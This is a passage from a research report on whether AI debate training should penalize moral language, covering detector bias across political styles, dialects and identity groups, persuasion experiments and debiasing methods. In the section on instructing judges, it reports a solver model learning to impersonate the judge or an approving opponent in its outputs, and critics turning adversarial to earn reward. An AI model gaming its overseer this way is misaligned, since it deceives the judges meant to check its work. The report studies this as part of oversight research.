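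The most accurate corrections used labeled documents from each group. In one, prediction-powered inference, researchers compare the classifier's labels with the experts' labels on a sample from the group, then add the average difference to the classifier's estimate for the whole group. If the classifier finds moral language in 10% of the sample and the experts find it in 14%, researchers raise the estimate for that group by 4 percentage points.

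With about 58 labeled documents per language, the correction detected 86% of the clear differences, compared with 49% for the uncorrected counts at matched cutoffs. With about six per language, it did worse than no correction. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the correction to the habits of each language's labeling team.

These methods correct an estimate for a whole group and can't identify which passages the detector wrongly flagged. They are therefore useful for auditing a penalty, but they don't directly correct the score of any one speech.

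Language models prompted to label the values did much worse. Gemma-2-9B, the best of four models that Yeste and Rosso tried, overcounted values by 61% to 86% when prompted with examples and undercounted them by 54% after further training. These models are old and small by current standards, but larger ones need the same check, because a model can label single sentences fairly well and still produce a wrong comparison between groups.

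### Language models with political leanings

When a language model acts as the detector, its own political leanings could also affect the scores. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families a 62-question political test in 14 languages. The test places respondents on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The larger models mostly leaned left and libertarian. For example, the largest Gemma model gave the left-leaning answer to 71% of the economic questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

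A model's exact position depended on the language and wording of the instructions. Changing the language typically moved it by 0.5 to 0.8 points on scales from −10 to 10. The smallest Gemma model scored near the center, but its answers were no more consistent than random ones, so its score doesn't indicate moderate views.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how taking on a political view affects a model's judgments of posts. They had each model take the same political test while playing 200,000 invented personas, and kept the personas with the most extreme results. Three text-only models then played these personas while classifying 10,000 posts as hate speech or not.

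Llama 3.1 70B was about as accurate with right-wing authoritarian personas (78.9%) as with left-wing libertarian ones (77.9%), but it flagged more posts with the left-wing personas (36.7% instead of 31.5%). It caught more of the hateful posts (83.5% instead of 73.8%) and also flagged more of the harmless ones (about 24% instead of 20%, calculated from the published figures). The persona mostly changed the model's threshold for flagging a post. A shift like this would raise the penalty for both debaters and would not by itself favor either.

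The result was different for 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labeled hateful. The table shows how often each model agreed when given personas from the economic left and right.

| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B: left / right persona | Qwen2.5 32B: left / right persona | Llama 3.1 70B: left / right persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% / 47.9% | 54.0% / 37.3% | 69.6% / 51.0% |
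| Democrats | 54.8% / 41.5% | 49.8% / 44.4% | 64.9% / 49.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% / 42.0% | 43.4% / 50.9% | 53.9% / 61.6% |
| Republicans | 51.2% / 40.6% | 45.1% / 51.4% | 55.5% / 68.0% |

The smallest model flagged more of everything when it had a left-wing persona, which again looks like a change of threshold. The two larger models were stricter about attacks on whichever side their persona belonged to. A single change of threshold can't produce that switch, so the persona made these two models' errors differ between the political sides.

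Suppose one debater attacks liberals and the other attacks conservatives, each in one passage out of ten. If Llama 3.1 70B with a left-wing persona scored the debate, the debater who attacks liberals would lose about 0.003 more reward than the other at λ = 0.2. With a right-wing persona, the debater who attacks conservatives would lose about 0.002 more. These gaps are small because the example includes few attacks. They would grow if the model showed the same skew on ordinary criticism of each side, which Civelli and colleagues did not test.

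A model's default leaning may have a similar but weaker effect, which matters more in practice because nobody would deliberately give a detector an extreme persona. The study doesn't show whether it does, because it has no results without a persona for the posts about political groups. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but the effect was clearest in the largest of them, which is a reason to repeat the test on current models.

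Debevc and colleagues also examined hate speech detection, using 13,320 posts split equally among ten target groups and between hateful and harmless. Political personas had a modest influence, and the choice of persona and its wording accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average hate score, on a 0-to-1 scale. The differences between target groups were more serious, with AUC averaged over the eight models ranging from 0.57 for posts about women to 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people.

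Personas did reduce accuracy on a different task, in which the models had to decide whether a short debate topic expressed a positive or negative view of its subject. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a centrist persona. The test had only 30 topics, so these figures are rough. Even without a persona, the models had trouble with topics such as voter photo ID and abstinence-only sex education, where the correct answer tended to go against their apparent leaning.

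The most worrying result for a penalty came from models given no persona. The published precision and recall imply that the largest Gemma model wrongly flagged about 67% of the harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people, compared with about 25% of those about Christians. The largest Qwen model showed nearly the same gap, at about 62% and 27%. Both models distinguished hateful posts from harmless ones about equally well for the two groups, but they gave higher scores to posts about LGBTQ+ people, so the same cutoff was in effect much stricter for those posts.

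Suppose that in a debate about whether a religious employer may refuse to hire gay applicants, three in ten of one side's passages concern gay people and three in ten of the other side's concern Christians. If all of these passages were harmless and the Gemma model's error rates applied, the side that talks about gay people would lose about 0.025 more reward at λ = 0.2, nearly as much as the 0.028 handicap in the example of styles A and B. The true gap would probably be smaller, since the posts came from hate speech research and even the harmless ones may resemble abuse more than a debate speech does. Both model families also date from 2025, and a detector of moral language might not share the fault. Dixon and colleagues' template test would be an easy way to check whether it does.

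## Experiments on debate and moral persuasion: what a penalty would remove

Whether a skewed penalty is worth using depends on how much distortion and how much reasoning it removes from a debate. None of the debate studies covered here trained debaters with a moral-language penalty, so the case for one has to be inferred from other kinds of rhetoric and other audiences.

### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

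The most direct evidence for a penalty is still the 8.6-point shift in Liu and colleagues' detective debates (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each participant read one of 68 debates, chose a culprit and earned an extra 50 cents for being right. In the manipulated debates, a language model had rewritten one side's last two speeches using one of four tactics and left the other side's speeches unchanged.

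| Tactic | Shift toward the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Early framing | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Every interval in the table includes zero, so the experiment shows that the tactics work as a group but not that any one of them does. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been a sensible response to a fuller case. The closest any tactic came to moral language was one of the seven fallacies the model could use, "moral equivalence", which means treating a minor wrong as if it were as bad as a grave one.

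Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore reflect tactics selected because they worked. Training selects tactics in much the same way, so the figure may be more relevant to AI debate, although the debaters in this study were told to use them.

If moral language had the same effect, the experiment would give a rough estimate of the λ needed to cancel it. Suppose a debater turns 30% of its passages from neutral to moralized, and the detector flags 80% of moralized passages and 10% of neutral ones. The debater's flag rate rises by 21 percentage points. To cancel a gain of 8.6 points in the chance of winning, λ would have to be 0.086 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.41. The ends of the confidence interval give λ values of 0.14 and 0.68. At λ = 0.41, the handicap in the example of styles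 A and B roughly doubles, from 0.028 to 0.057, and at 0.68 it reaches 0.095.

The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People may discount rhetoric once they notice it. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and rejecting a side may have made them more willing to call it biased.

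Speaking order made a larger difference than style. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A designer can address this by running each debate in both orders, without removing any arguments.

Evidence about moral language itself comes mostly from social media. In five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people, Brady and Van Bavel found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more inclined to share them. These experiments show a causal effect, but again only on sharing. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analyzed nearly 1.3 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions. Outrage in the posts predicted how far a petition spread but not how many signatures it received.

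Moral language may also make an exchange more hostile. Solovev and Pröllochs (2022), in *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, collected 691,234 tweets that American politicians, television journalists and activists posted in 2021, along with about 35.5 million replies. The odds that a reply contained hate speech were 10.8% higher for each additional moral word in a politician's tweet, 14.7% higher for a journalist's and 16.5% higher for an activist's. Purely emotional words made almost no difference. But few replies were hateful. The average share for politicians was 3.3%, which one more moral word would raise to about 3.6%.

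The study can't show that the moral words caused the hate. A tweet about abortion or racism is likely to contain moral words, and it is likely to attract hateful replies however it is worded. Solovev and Pröllochs adjusted for differences between authors and for features such as length, complexity and emotional words, but the article does not list the tweet's subject among its controls. Their hate speech classifier also had a balanced accuracy of only 0.70 (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on other replies). It was trained on one of the two Twitter collections in which Sap and colleagues found a skew against African American English. If it wrongly flags replies that merely discuss race, tweets about racism will seem to attract more hate than they do.

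Even if moral language did cause hateful replies, that would be weak support for penalizing it in debate. Hateful replies come from readers who choose to reply, while a debate judge has to read both sides and decide. Solovev and Pröllochs do not recommend that people avoid moral language.

### Which moral arguments persuade whom

Moral arguments can also persuade people by appealing to things they care about. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested this on 375 Americans, 39% of them liberal and 43% conservative. Participants rated their agreement with nine stances on a scale from −100 to 100, including a ban on pornography, universal healthcare, same-sex marriage and keeping up military spending. They rated the stances again a week later. Before the second rating, one group read a short argument for each stance based on loyalty,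 authority or purity (the binding foundations), another read arguments based on care or fairness (the individualizing foundations), and a third read no arguments.

People who saw no argument agreed slightly less the second time. The table shows how much further, on average, people moved after seeing each kind of argument than after seeing none.

| Kind of argument | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
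| Binding | −2.2 (not significant) | +8.0 |
| Individualizing | +8.9 | +9.2 |

Individualizing arguments therefore worked on both groups, and binding arguments worked only on conservatives. People's moral concerns predicted these changes better than their politics did. Among those who read individualizing arguments, each additional point on a 0-to-5 scale of concern for care and fairness was associated with 10.7 more points of change. Ideology no longer made a significant difference once the analysis included such scores.

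These results suggest what three versions of a penalty would do. Suppose each is heavy enough that a debater drops the penalized arguments entirely and uses whichever remaining kind works best. The figures show how far the debater could still move each judge.

| Arguments penalized | Liberal judge | Conservative judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Binding only | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Individualizing only | 0 | 8.0 |
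| Both | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing only binding arguments doesn't hurt a debater that can make its case in terms of care or fairness. A debater that can't loses up to 8 points with a conservative judge and none with a liberal one. In the dispute over the lead pipes, a debater whose whole argument is that the company betrayed the town would be in this position.

Penalizing only individualizing arguments has a larger effect. A liberal judge would no longer hear any moral argument that moves them, but binding arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, could still move a conservative judge almost as far as before. Both debaters face the same judge, so the penalty helps whichever side has the better binding arguments, and only if the judge is conservative. Before a panel split evenly between liberals and conservatives, a debater who switched from individualizing to binding arguments would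 move the average judge by about 3 points instead of 9.

Penalizing appeals to both the individualizing and binding foundations treats liberal and conservative judges alike but removes everything that moved either group. In practice, this penalty could end up close to a penalty on individualizing appeals alone, because the general-purpose models in Skórski and Landowska's test missed most binding appeals. Debaters would therefore have a reason to switch to binding appeals.

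The table probably overstates what a penalty on words would remove. Jansson and Strimling did not test arguments without moral content, so some of the movement may have come from reading any reason at all. Several of their arguments could also be reworded to avoid the penalty and still make the same point. The binding argument for same-sex marriage, that stable relationships make a stable society and that children need stability, already contains few moral words. A detector can also make the opposite error and count nonmoral language as moral. Jansson and Strimling note that the moral foundations dictionary lists "defense" as an individualizing word, although it can simply name what an army does.

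The effects are small, about 9 points on a 200-point scale, and the experiment measured them immediately after people had read a few sentences. The participants were online workers in 2018. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In one that Jansson and Strimling cite, binding rhetoric increased conservatives' support for progressive candidates without reducing liberals' support. In another, liberals responded to liberal positions in either kind of moral language.

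In a pilot study, Jansson and Strimling asked 88 people to argue for ten moral stances. Liberals relied more on individualizing arguments, while conservatives used individualizing and binding arguments about equally. People seem to argue in the terms that persuade them. An AI debater in training, by contrast, earns reward only by persuading the judge. If it doesn't know the judge's politics, individualizing arguments are the safer choice, whichever answer it defends. Training might therefore reduce binding language even without a penalty on it.

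### Supporters who dislike the wording

People can also object to moral language on their own side. *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces* (Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people would share messages for causes they agreed with. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design and results. In two experiments on abortion, with 378 and 392 participants, people read a message from an invented local organization. One version used language about autonomy, rights and harm, and the other used language about social order, spiritual purity and the sanctity of the family.

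Liberals were less willing to share the message for abortion rights when it used binding language. Conservatives were about equally willing to share the message against abortion in either version. Two larger experiments on immigration had the same result. In these experiments, 1,468 people judged a message against separating immigrant families and 922 judged one for stronger border control. Some participants imagined posting the message publicly, and others imagined endorsing it on an anonymous platform. There was some evidence that liberals' reluctance was slightly stronger when they imagined posting publicly.

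A fifth experiment, with 389 people, looked for the reason. Liberals thought that binding language would spread conservative values, and the more strongly they thought so, the less willing they were to share such language. This last link is a correlation, and the sharing decisions were hypothetical. The samples also leaned liberal, so very conservative people might react differently.

Liberals do not always avoid language that appeals to conservative values. In *Willingness to use moral reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked American liberals to choose a message that would persuade conservatives to be more pro-environmental. Most chose the one written to fit conservative values because they thought it would work better. Those who opposed the tactic were concerned about integrity. Liberals may be more willing to use such language in a message meant only to persuade conservatives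 than in a post on their own account, which shows their friends what they stand for.

An AI debater has no friends whose approval it might lose, so it could defend abortion rights in the language of family and order if that won more debates. For human debaters, the findings suggest that rewording would be harder for liberals than for conservatives. Conservatives could replace binding language with individualizing language and keep their supporters' goodwill. Liberals who had to switch to binding language, because a detector flagged care and fairness more often, would be using language that their own side is reluctant to repeat.

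### Questions of fact and questions of value

The main debate experiments have all used questions with a known answer, such as who committed a crime, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, or whether supersonic airliners ever flew. Moral wording is mostly irrelevant to such questions, so a penalty would remove little that a judge needs. But in a detective story, "his partner betrayed him" can be a plain statement of motive, and a detector that flags "betrayed" would penalize a debater for mentioning that evidence. Still, among Liu and colleagues' participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

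The stances in Jansson and Strimling's study show that, on questions of value, giving up moral words weakens some arguments much more than others. One binding argument for universal healthcare speaks of "purifying" America of diseases spread by uninsured people. A debater could drop that word and still make a claim about infection that the judge can check. The binding argument against letting police strike a suspect is that punishment is for the courts to decide, which a debater can restate as a point of law. But the binding argument against infidelity is that it betrays a commitment to one's closest ally, and a debater who can't mention betrayal or loyalty can only describe the affair.

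A penalty would remove less of the individualizing argument against infidelity, because that argument lists effects on the spouse, such as lost confidence and fear of abandonment, which a debater can state neutrally as factual claims. Even if the detector made no mistakes, a penalty could therefore favor moral views that judge actions by their consequences over views based on duties and bonds. This divide does not match the one between left and right, since an argument from equal rights also loses much of its force when restated as a list of effects.

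The danger a penalty is meant to prevent may also be greatest on questions of value. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a good argument from one that only seems plausible or flatters the judge. A judge can check a calculation regardless of the debater's tone, but has no comparable way to settle whether a policy is unjust.

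This also makes the penalty hard to test on moral questions, where it matters most. On factual questions, researchers can compare accuracy with and without the penalty. But whether a company ought to pay for new pipes has no agreed answer to check against, so a change in verdicts could mean that the penalty removed either a distortion or a good reason. Many real debates mix the two kinds of question. Whether the company's pipes released the lead is a factual question, and a penalty would do less harm there than on the question of who should pay.

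### Telling the judge to ignore persuasive language

A simpler method is to leave the debaters' reward unchanged and instruct the judge instead. Kenton and colleagues did this in their experiments on mathematics problems, where the judge's instructions included "Ignore persuasive language."

The instruction did not protect a judge who heard only one side. Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving opponent. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

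Adding a critic raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers instead of a judge. The gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training went on. The judge received the same instruction with and without the critic, so the critic must account for the difference. The study had no condition without the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction helped.

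Judgments sometimes improved even when both sides used heated language. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. When they let the solver reply, it also used capitals and made accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics and its verdicts became more accurate. A penalty on tone would have counted those debates as worse, even though the solver's reply improved the verdicts.

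On the other hand, the experiment shows why an instruction may be too weak to control debaters. Some critics were told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and others to find the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both kinds behaved in the same adversarial way because attacking earned more reward. A penalty changes the reward itself, as the study's word limit did. But a program can count words without error, while a detector of moral language makes mistakes that may affect one side more than the other.

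Instructing the judge to discount merely persuasive language has the same problem, because the judge has to decide which language that is. An AI judge that treats "equality" as a reason but "loyalty" as rhetoric would discount one side's arguments. An auditor would find this skew harder to detect than a skewed detector's, because the judge produces no separate score for moral language. The auditor could look for it by comparing verdicts on matched debates with and without the instruction.

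Having judges check claims may work better than having them ignore tone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score (the average of F1 for correct and incorrect answers) by about 14 to 16 points under the main prompts. It made no difference for the other two.

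In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two pairs, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarize its objections as if they were testimony. The pattern is tentative because there were only five pairs, but it suggests that a judge who verifies claims has less need for a penalty on wording, at least where there is something to verify.

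### Human and AI judges

Any penalty would also have to suit the judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the effect of debate varied widely between judges. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
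| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. People improved most but remained far less accurate than most of the AI judges. People also had more room to improve, because Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

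A fairer comparison uses AI judges instructed to hold a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half. Their accuracy began near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose by about 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Hearing only one side did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

If judges respond so differently to the same debates, they may also respond differently to moral language. A value of λ chosen to protect human judges could be too high or too low for an AI judge, and a value chosen for one model might not suit its successor. Carro and colleagues did not vary the debaters' style, so their results can't show which judges are most swayed by moral wording.

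Carro and colleagues improved human verdicts by having several people read each debate and vote, without restricting what debaters said. The group's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges produced no further gain, and voting produced no significant gain for AI judges. The study tested only factual questions. On political questions, a panel with mixed views might also reduce the effect of appeals that move only one group, such as the binding arguments in Jansson and Strimling's experiment.

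## Attempts to reduce the skew, and what they cost

Most attempts to make detectors fairer concern toxicity, dialect and identity terms. None of the experiments below corrected a moral-language detector, but they show which kinds of repair have worked on similar tools and what else those repairs changed.

### Debiasing toxicity classifiers

The early experiments date from 2021. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the larger of the two Twitter collections in which Sap and colleagues had found a skew against African American English (AAE). A classifier trained on that collection in the ordinary way wrongly marked 16.8% of non-toxic AAE tweets as toxic.

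The team tried three ways to lower that rate. First, they paired the classifier with a helper model that was given only a tweet's dialect, so that the classifier would learn to rely on other clues. Second, they kept only the hardest third of the training tweets, as measured by a classifier, since easy examples may teach shortcuts. Third, they used the language model GPT-3 to translate toxic-labeled AAE tweets into white-aligned English, and relabeled the original as non-toxic if a classifier rated the translation non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

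| Training | Non-toxic AAE tweets marked toxic | F1 | Extra flags on Black authors' tweets, compared with white authors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 0.923 | 5.4 points |
| Dialect helper model | 16.1% | 0.923 | 5.1 points |
| Random third of tweets | 16.7% | 0.922 | 5.0 points |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 0.926 | 5.3 points |
| Relabeled tweets | 12.7% | 0.916 | 3.7 points |

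Relabeling reduced both measures of skew the most. At λ = 0.2, it would reduce a harmless AAE speaker's loss of reward by about 0.008 per debate. F1 fell slightly, but this may not mean the detector got worse, because the test labels contain the same annotators' mistakes. Training on the hardest tweets reduced the errors on AAE but hardly changed the gap between Black and white authors. Even training on a random third of the data narrowed that gap more.

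The result fits the earlier finding that annotators judge AAE tweets less harshly when they know the dialect. But Zhou and colleagues warn against using their translation method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE. The translations could also remove an insult along with the dialect. In one, a reclaimed slur became "guy", which is a fair translation only if the writer meant no insult.

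Reducing one skew can also worsen another. When the team trained a classifier to rely less on swear words, its false positive rate on tweets containing them fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and its false positive rate on tweets with identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) instead rechecks tweets that a general classifier marks as toxic. If another model estimates that the tweet is in AAE, a classifier specialized in AAE makes the final decision. On the same Twitter collection, this lowered the false positive rate for AAE from 22.9% to 18.3% and left accuracy at 94.3%. But the test set had only about 17 non-toxic AAE tweets, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet per run. On a pooled set of hate speech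 labels, the specialized system increased the share of hateful AAE tweets missed from 52% to 80%.

### When a model learns from a skewed score

A skewed detector can do more harm when its scores shape what a model writes. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make the 2019 language model GPT-2 less toxic. They measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

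Stronger detoxification widened the gap between GPT-2's performance on African American English (AAE) and on white-aligned English. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. At the strongest setting of one detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high. Human readers also found that the detoxified models strayed from the subject more often when the prompt was in AAE.

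Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to toxicity data in which text containing African American English (AAE) or identity terms is often labeled toxic. A penalty on moral language, with its strength set by λ, could do similar damage. In a debate about whether an employer may refuse to hire gay applicants, a debater trained against a skewed detector might learn to avoid the word "gay" and so leave out much of the argument.

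More recent work has found dialect skew in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers, one better than the other. When they translated the prompts and answers into AAE by rule, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. So a designer could remove all dialect skew from the penalty and still have it in the judge's part of the reward.

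### Written exceptions

Language models that classify text from a written policy can instead be corrected by adding rules, without retraining. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) used one model to analyze another's mistakes on 480 labeled posts and write ten rules. The classifier checks the exceptions before the rules that define a violation, and each rule also specifies when it does not apply. Because the classifier cites the rules it used, an auditor can count the mistakes each rule fixes and causes.

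On 500 posts from HateXplain, the rules cut the false positive rate for non-hateful posts about the tracked groups from 40.9% to 16.8%. They corrected 79 errors and introduced 37 new ones. The average hides large differences between groups:

| Group mentioned | Non-hateful posts | Wrongly marked hateful before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 11 | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| African people | 23 | 60.9% | 34.8% |
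| Gay people | 29 | 31.0% | 0% |
| Women | 29 | 13.8% | 0% |

The gap between posts about Jewish people and posts about women barely narrowed, from 68 points to 64, although both rates fell. Both sets of posts are small, so the percentages are rough. On a second dataset, accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 7.4% to 18.5% (from 2 to 5 of 27 posts). The original policy had mostly missed hate in that dataset, so the new rules focused on finding more of it.

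A moral-language detector could make an exception for the German greeting "Sehr geehrte Damen und Herren" but still count a claim that veterans ought to be "geehrt" (honored). Each exception would need testing on the speech of both sides.

### Swap tests

Dixon and colleagues' template test is a swap test, which changes one feature of a text and compares the detector's scores. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, put the names of seven groups into 421 templates and ran them on four language models, each with a balanced accuracy above 95% on a standard hate speech test. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often.

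Differences in false positives between groups also mostly disappeared once the wording was identical. They came from reclaimed slurs that the full test set included for only some groups, not from a fault in the models, as had been suspected.

When Hy4 missed hate against women, it often described the hostility as personal dislike, although it labeled the same words an attack on a group when they named a different target. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close this gap, and one model then missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition did not mention.

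For a moral-language penalty, the designer would swap the moral vocabulary instead of a group's name. The table applies this to the water company, using invented scores from 0 to 1. The readers in the table are a politically mixed panel who rate how moralized each version is.

| Version | Argument | Detector | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "The company should pay for the new pipes. It supplied the water that contained the lead, and it can afford them now." | 0.10 | 0.10 |
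| Care | "The company should pay for the new pipes. It harmed the children who drank its water, and it must protect them now." | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | "The company should pay for the new pipes. It betrayed the neighbors who built its business, and it must support them now." | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The neutral version scores low, so the detector is probably not reacting to the subject or the demand for payment. The detector scores the care version 0.35 higher than the loyalty version, but readers see a difference of only 0.05. The other 0.30 is probably the detector's error, mainly because it underrates the loyalty version. If three in ten passages were like these and λ were 0.2, the debater who appeals to care would lose 0.021 more reward than the one who appeals to loyalty, and 0.018 of that would come from the error. If readers had rated the loyalty version at 0.45 as well, its lower score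 relative to the care version would have been correct.

However, the two versions make slightly different arguments. Medical records could support the claim that the company "harmed the children", while the claim that it "betrayed the neighbors" depends on what the company owed them. Betrayal also suggests a deliberate wrong, which harm does not. Children may move readers more than neighbors do. The readers' ratings correct for differences in how moralized the versions sound, but not in evidence or persuasiveness, so the test cannot show which debater would win.

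How the texts are rewritten can reverse the result. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on AAE texts paired with white mainstream English versions. When a rule-based program had produced the AAE text, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. With pairs written or translated by people, only six models significantly favored the mainstream version, and nine favored AAE. The program's translations may have lowered the AAE scores by sounding unnatural, but the human pairs also covered different subjects and came without a prompt.

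*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping only pairs that annotators find natural and on which the model's predictions are stable. Strict filtering could also remove the hard cases in which a detector fails. A debate designer could instead have people from both political sides write many pairs, arguing for and against each policy in both vocabularies. The designer could then distinguish a skew against loyalty language from a skew against one answer. If the gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, 100 pairs would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.06.

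Even then, the result may hold for only one language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares models' answers to paired requests for and against a position and finds that the models' political neutrality varies with the language of the prompt.

### Separate thresholds for each style

If swap tests show that a detector overflags one style, a designer could raise the threshold for flagging text in that style. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) explains that, for several common fairness standards, the most accurate classifier that meets the standard uses a different threshold for each group. The designer still has to choose a standard, because equal flag rates and equal error rates conflict.

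Changing a single threshold for all groups is a less reliable way to reduce the skew. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 brought Perspective's flag rates for different groups closer together but moved those of GCNL, another moderation tool, further apart.

Using a separate λ for each style would have a similar effect on the reward. In the example where errors raise style A's flag rate to 45%, compared with 31% for style B, lowering style A's λ from 0.2 to 0.138 would make both debaters lose 0.062.

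But someone has to decide which style each debater is using. Dialect is already hard to classify. Three of the 17 errors that Halevy and colleagues examined arose because their system mistook other English for AAE. Political styles are less distinct than dialects, and Democratic candidates such as Andrew Yang have used vocabulary close to the Republicans'.

Debaters could also exploit the lower λ. A style B debater who added enough typical style A phrases to be classified as style A, without moralizing more, would lose 0.043 instead of 0.062, so training would reward adding those phrases.

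### Detectors that report disagreement

A detector could instead estimate how different groups of annotators would label a passage. In the earlier example about the national anthem, 80% of one pool and 30% of the other marked each passage as outrage. If the penalty used the lower of the two estimates, both passages would count as 0.3 and both debaters would lose 0.06, whichever pool had more annotators. But this method would give only a light penalty to language that only one group recognizes as harmful, even when that group is right.

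Detectors are not yet good at such estimates. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and another with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. On disputed posts, the first matched the majority label 57.7% of the time and the second 54.5%, no better than the ordinary classifier's 58%. But the second was less overconfident. When it was wrong about borderline posts, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary classifier.

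Agreement with the majority label is an odd test for a detector meant to preserve minority views, and the researchers averaged the 106 outputs before scoring them. But *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) directly tested whether classifiers could predict which Arabic comments annotators would disagree about when labeling sexism. Classifiers trained on the proportion of annotators who chose each label beat a simple word-based method by only 0.01 to 0.08 in AUC.

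Detectors that predict individual annotators' ratings are often least accurate on the dissenting views they are supposed to preserve. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for predicting these ratings on 46 datasets, including the one from *Annotators with Attitudes*. The more an annotator disagreed with the others, the less accurate the predictions were. Predictions were not significantly worse for annotators who had supplied fewer ratings, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not solve the problem.

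Even with a good estimate of disagreement, the designer would still have to decide what to do with it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that most fairness evaluations in the field describe differences without setting a standard for what is fair.

### Penalizing only unsupported moral claims

Another option is to penalize a debater for a moral claim only if the opponent challenges it and the judge agrees that it lacks support. If one debater says that a company betrayed a town, the other can ask what promise the company broke. The first debater could answer with a contract in which the company agreed to replace old pipes, and would lose no reward. Calm appeals to duty would usually avoid the penalty, and a detector's mistakes would matter much less.

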